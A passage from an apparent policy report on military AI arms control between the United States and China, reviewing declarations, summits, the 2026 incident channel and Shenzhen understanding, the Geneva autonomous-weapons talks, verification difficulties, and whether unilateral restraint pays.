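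Use has grown much faster than these problems have shrunk. In 2025, a senior official said that fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's three million staff used AI in their work. A year later, GenAI.mil alone had a million users. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as such tools become normal, forces risk giving up human consideration for speed. This loss of consideration is hard to detect from counts of users, prompts or targets, because those counts rise whether or not people are still thinking carefully.

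The public evidence is probably skewed, though not all in one direction. Companies and commanders announce successes, while failures tend to come out through leaks, lawsuits or visible damage to civilian sites such as schools. Secrecy can also hide good results, since a commander whose software found an enemy's submarines would not want to reveal it. The Pentagon has plausible security reasons to withhold accuracy figures for Maven. It has a weaker case for withholding them for the DASH experiments, which it ran at an unclassified level so that outside companies could take part. It could publish every tool's error rate without naming the companies, so that others could judge how typical the 97% was.

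## Diplomatic cases: whether rivals match restraint

The case for speed assumes that rivals would not match American restraint. In a clean test of that assumption, one state would give up something it values and see whether its rival did the same. Diplomacy on military AI has not produced such a test, mostly because governments have promised things they were already doing. Planners can still learn from it which promises China will make and which it avoids. Planners in Beijing also have to ask whether Washington would match Chinese restraint.

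| Attempt | United States | China | Legally binding? | Way to check compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Led it | Stayed out | No | None |
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed | No | None |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | No | None |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | No | None |
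| Summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | No | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Apparently not | Each side can see whether the other answers |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Agreed, according to the treasury secretary | Has confirmed only a general principle | Apparently not | None announced |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Opposed a mandate for a treaty | Unclear | Undecided | Undecided |

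### Declarations and summits

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final text that November. States that endorse it promise to review new systems for their legality, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential ones and train users not to rely on them too much. They also promise to test systems throughout their working lives and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

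China's absence from the declaration does not clearly show a refusal to match restraint, because the declaration closely followed existing American policy and Washington gave up very little by going first. Beijing may also have objected to joining an American project, whatever it thought about testing. Its absence is better evidence of who can lead such an effort than of what the PLA would do if the Pentagon tested its software for longer.

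The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) avoid part of this problem because the Netherlands and South Korea started them. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, signed a short call to action. The Seoul summit produced a more detailed "blueprint for action", which about 60 states supported, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 states present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since each wanted responsible limits but feared handicapping itself against its adversaries.

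Seoul fits the premise best, because both rivals were offered the same text and only the United States accepted it. But the American refusal in A Coruña is hard to explain as a response to China. It came less than a month after Hegseth told the Pentagon in a memorandum to move faster, and the administration had other reasons to dislike such documents. Both powers signed the first text, one signed the second and neither signed the third. The texts became more specific over the same period, but that may be a coincidence, since there were only three summits and the American president changed between the last two.

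### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar pledges. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but Russia did not join them.

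This is the clearest case in which the United States committed itself first and China followed, two years later. China probably gave up nothing by doing so. The Communist Party guards its control of the army closely, and no Chinese leader is likely to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without him.

The joint statement was also narrower than the American pledge because it covers only the decision itself, not the actions that inform it. If an AI system misread radar data and reported an incoming attack, and a leader then ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision, so neither government would have broken the commitment it made in Lima. An agreement on warning systems would address that danger, but it would also cover software that both militaries want.

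### The September 2026 agreement

Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text has "AI". Because the texts match so closely, it is fairly safe to conclude that the two governments agreed on the wording.

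Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel between the two countries or what each side would have to tell the other. A malfunctioning armed drone and a cyberattack by criminals using a Chinese model might both qualify, but they would involve different officials.

The dialogue also began among trade officials, with the first session held within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel before the summit and announced the launch of the dialogue in November, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Bessent can talk to Beijing about chips and commercial models, but handling a drone collision near Taiwan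 would require military officers on both sides.

China and the United States separately agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese text was one page long and gave few details. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to keep the relationship stable beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

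A communication channel doesn't require either side to limit what it builds, so the agreement is little evidence of whether China would slow down if America did. The channel's value depends on whether anyone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined even though the two militaries already had a telephone link.

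### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he described in at least three ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report. The wordings differ in how much they would cover:

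| Bessent's words | What they would cover |
| --- | --- |
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every decision, including which of 300 targets to strike first |
| "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | The whole conduct of a major action, but not minor ones |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the order that starts a major operation |

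The first wording would require both countries to give up fully autonomous weapons. The last would allow a president to order a campaign and leave every later choice to software. The war with Iran would have met the last standard because a president ordered it. The strike on the school at Minab would probably have met all three if a person made the final decision.

The official Chinese account is more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Its Chinese-language report does not mention military decisions or list human control among the points the two leaders agreed on. According to the same report, Trump proposed cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes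 the two men's approaches as contrasting, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

Xi had already called for human control over AI technologies at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated the idea in October, Xinhua reported. Bessent may therefore have mistaken a familiar Chinese phrase for a military commitment. Alternatively, Xi may have said more in the meeting than Beijing wanted to publish, or Chinese officials may think "always under human control" already covers weapons.

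Bessent insisted that the understanding would survive competition between the two countries, though in the same interview he called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said American companies needed to keep their lead. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they published one agreed sentence there about military decisions, as their governments did in September about the channel, it would be much easier to tell what China has accepted.

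### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

Only the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could lead to a binding treaty that includes all the major powers. The convention, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which its 128 parties add protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Consensus has produced limits before. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined it, though it has no inspectors. But blinding lasers promised little military advantage and armies had hardly begun to use them, so they were easier to give up than drones that can find their own targets.

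Since 2023, a group of government experts has been working on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair circulated a draft and revised it after each round. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts agreed on a set of elements in September 2026. The group works by consensus, so neither Washington nor Moscow can have blocked the agreement.

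Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed turning the elements into a protocol within a year, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The Peruvian diplomat in charge of the issue proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject. The resolution is not binding, but the vote shows how few governments oppose the idea in principle.

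The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended a day late, on the 21st. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

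The United States argued for voluntary norms, but its argument was less persuasive because it had not signed those on offer in A Coruña nine months earlier. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments wrote those laws without automated targeting in mind.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, though Jurist describes the same total as including states that are merely open to negotiating. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts can now draft an instrument instead of listing its elements, but any party can still refuse to make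 it binding in 2028.

China's position is less clear. Jurist does not name it among the opponents. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, China described the weapons that worried it as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. That year it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Hardly any weapon an army would want to buy meets the paper's description, so such a ban would have constrained the PLA very little. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry stressed the United Nations' central role in governing AI, Xinhua reported.

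The consensus rule also makes it hard to tell what China would do. When the United States and Russia object, China does not have to, so it can appear more willing to accept a binding limit than it is. An American planner therefore cannot cite Geneva as proof that China would reject such a limit. A Chinese planner has better grounds for thinking that the United States would reject one, at least for now.

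### Why software is hard to inspect

A small attack drone carries a camera, a processor and a radio. One version of its software marks a possible target, sends the picture to an operator and waits for approval, while another attacks as soon as its confidence score reaches a threshold. The drone looks the same in both cases, and a technician could switch versions in minutes, perhaps by changing a single setting.

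Nuclear arms control depended on objects that are difficult to change or hide. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year and count what they found. Counting works less well for drones. If a state loaded forbidden software on 5% of its 10,000 drones, an inspector who examined 50 at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one violation. But with a few hours' warning, the state could replace the software on those 500 drones, which would reduce the chance to zero, and then load the forbidden software again after the inspector left.

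Inspectors would also need to read the code, and few armed forces would allow that, because someone who knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise the tank. Observing a drone in combat isn't enough either, because an outsider who sees it dive on a truck cannot tell whether an operator approved the attack or the software carried it out without approval.

Even perfect access to a weapon's software would not show how carefully its operator reviews each strike. A drone might require human approval for every strike, but its operator might approve each one in two seconds without looking. A treaty could set a minimum review time, but it could not ensure that operators used that time to consider the strike.

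### What states could still check

Some promises are easier to verify because they concern people and procedures. Two governments could exchange testing standards and invite each other's officers to watch a demonstration, such as switching off a drone in flight. They could also make later changes to test records detectable by using a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Each side would give the other the hash of a test report but keep the report secret. After an accident, it could release the report, and the other side could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the report. This would not prove that the tests were any good, or that the drone in the accident ran the tested software.

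If the United States and China both promised to test military AI carefully, American compliance would probably be easier to check. Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's testing office are public, and American reporters learned a good deal about the errors behind Minab. A comparable change in the PLA might never become public. The Pentagon would therefore face more criticism than the PLA for breaking the promise.

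Incident notification can often be checked because the other side sees the incident. If a Chinese drone crashed beside an American ship, the Navy could compare what it saw with what Beijing reported and learn within hours whether the channel worked. The two governments would first have to agree on which incidents to report. These might include an uncrewed vehicle crossing a border after losing contact or a system firing without an order. Neither government would see incidents deep inside the other's territory, but those are also less likely to start a conflict between them.

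Governments will not let rivals inspect their nuclear command systems, but they can publish their rules, put them into law and explain them to each other's officers. In December 2024, Congress wrote the principle of human control over nuclear use into a law that foreign governments can read. The Lima statement is also easier to trust than most unverified promises, because neither leader has much to gain by breaking it.

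### Whether restraint pays without a match

Planners object that an unverified promise rewards whoever breaks it. If both sides promise to keep a person in control of every drone and one side breaks the promise, radio jamming will stop the honest side's drones while the other side's keep attacking. The honest side may not discover the violation until the war has begun.

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The 1972 treaty banning such weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing it. That programme ran for almost two more decades. A state may also abandon limits that its enemy never accepted. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined, because they feared a Russian attack.

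Soviet cheating was serious, but it did not make American restraint on biological weapons a mistake. That restraint does not seem to have harmed the United States much. Its leaders considered the weapons unreliable and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so an arsenal to match the Soviet one would have added expense and danger for little benefit. The Soviet programme also killed at least 60 of the country's own people in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk.

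Some limits on AI also benefit the state that adopts them, whatever its rivals do. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for enemies and shot them down, killing three airmen. More realistic tests and better training might have saved them, regardless of what Iraq did. A human check on nuclear launches also protects the state that adopts it. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every 20 years and officers catch 95% of them. With officers in control, a mistaken launch would occur about once in 400 years, compared with once in 20 if the system launched automatically. The country gets that benefit even if its rival automates everything, which makes the limit stable. The Pentagon already accepts this reasoning in part. Its Directive 3000.09 has required senior review of autonomous weapons since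 2012, without waiting for China to adopt a similar rule.

The argument does not cover every limit. A ship under attack from 50 missiles may have to let its defences fire automatically, because its crew cannot approve 50 shots in time. A state that alone banned drones that choose their own targets would be at a disadvantage in a war with heavy jamming, and might lose battles. Negotiators would need reciprocity and a way to check compliance for a limit like that. By contrast, the Pentagon could test targeting software for longer, or require staff to re-check old records before a strike, without any commitment from Beijing.
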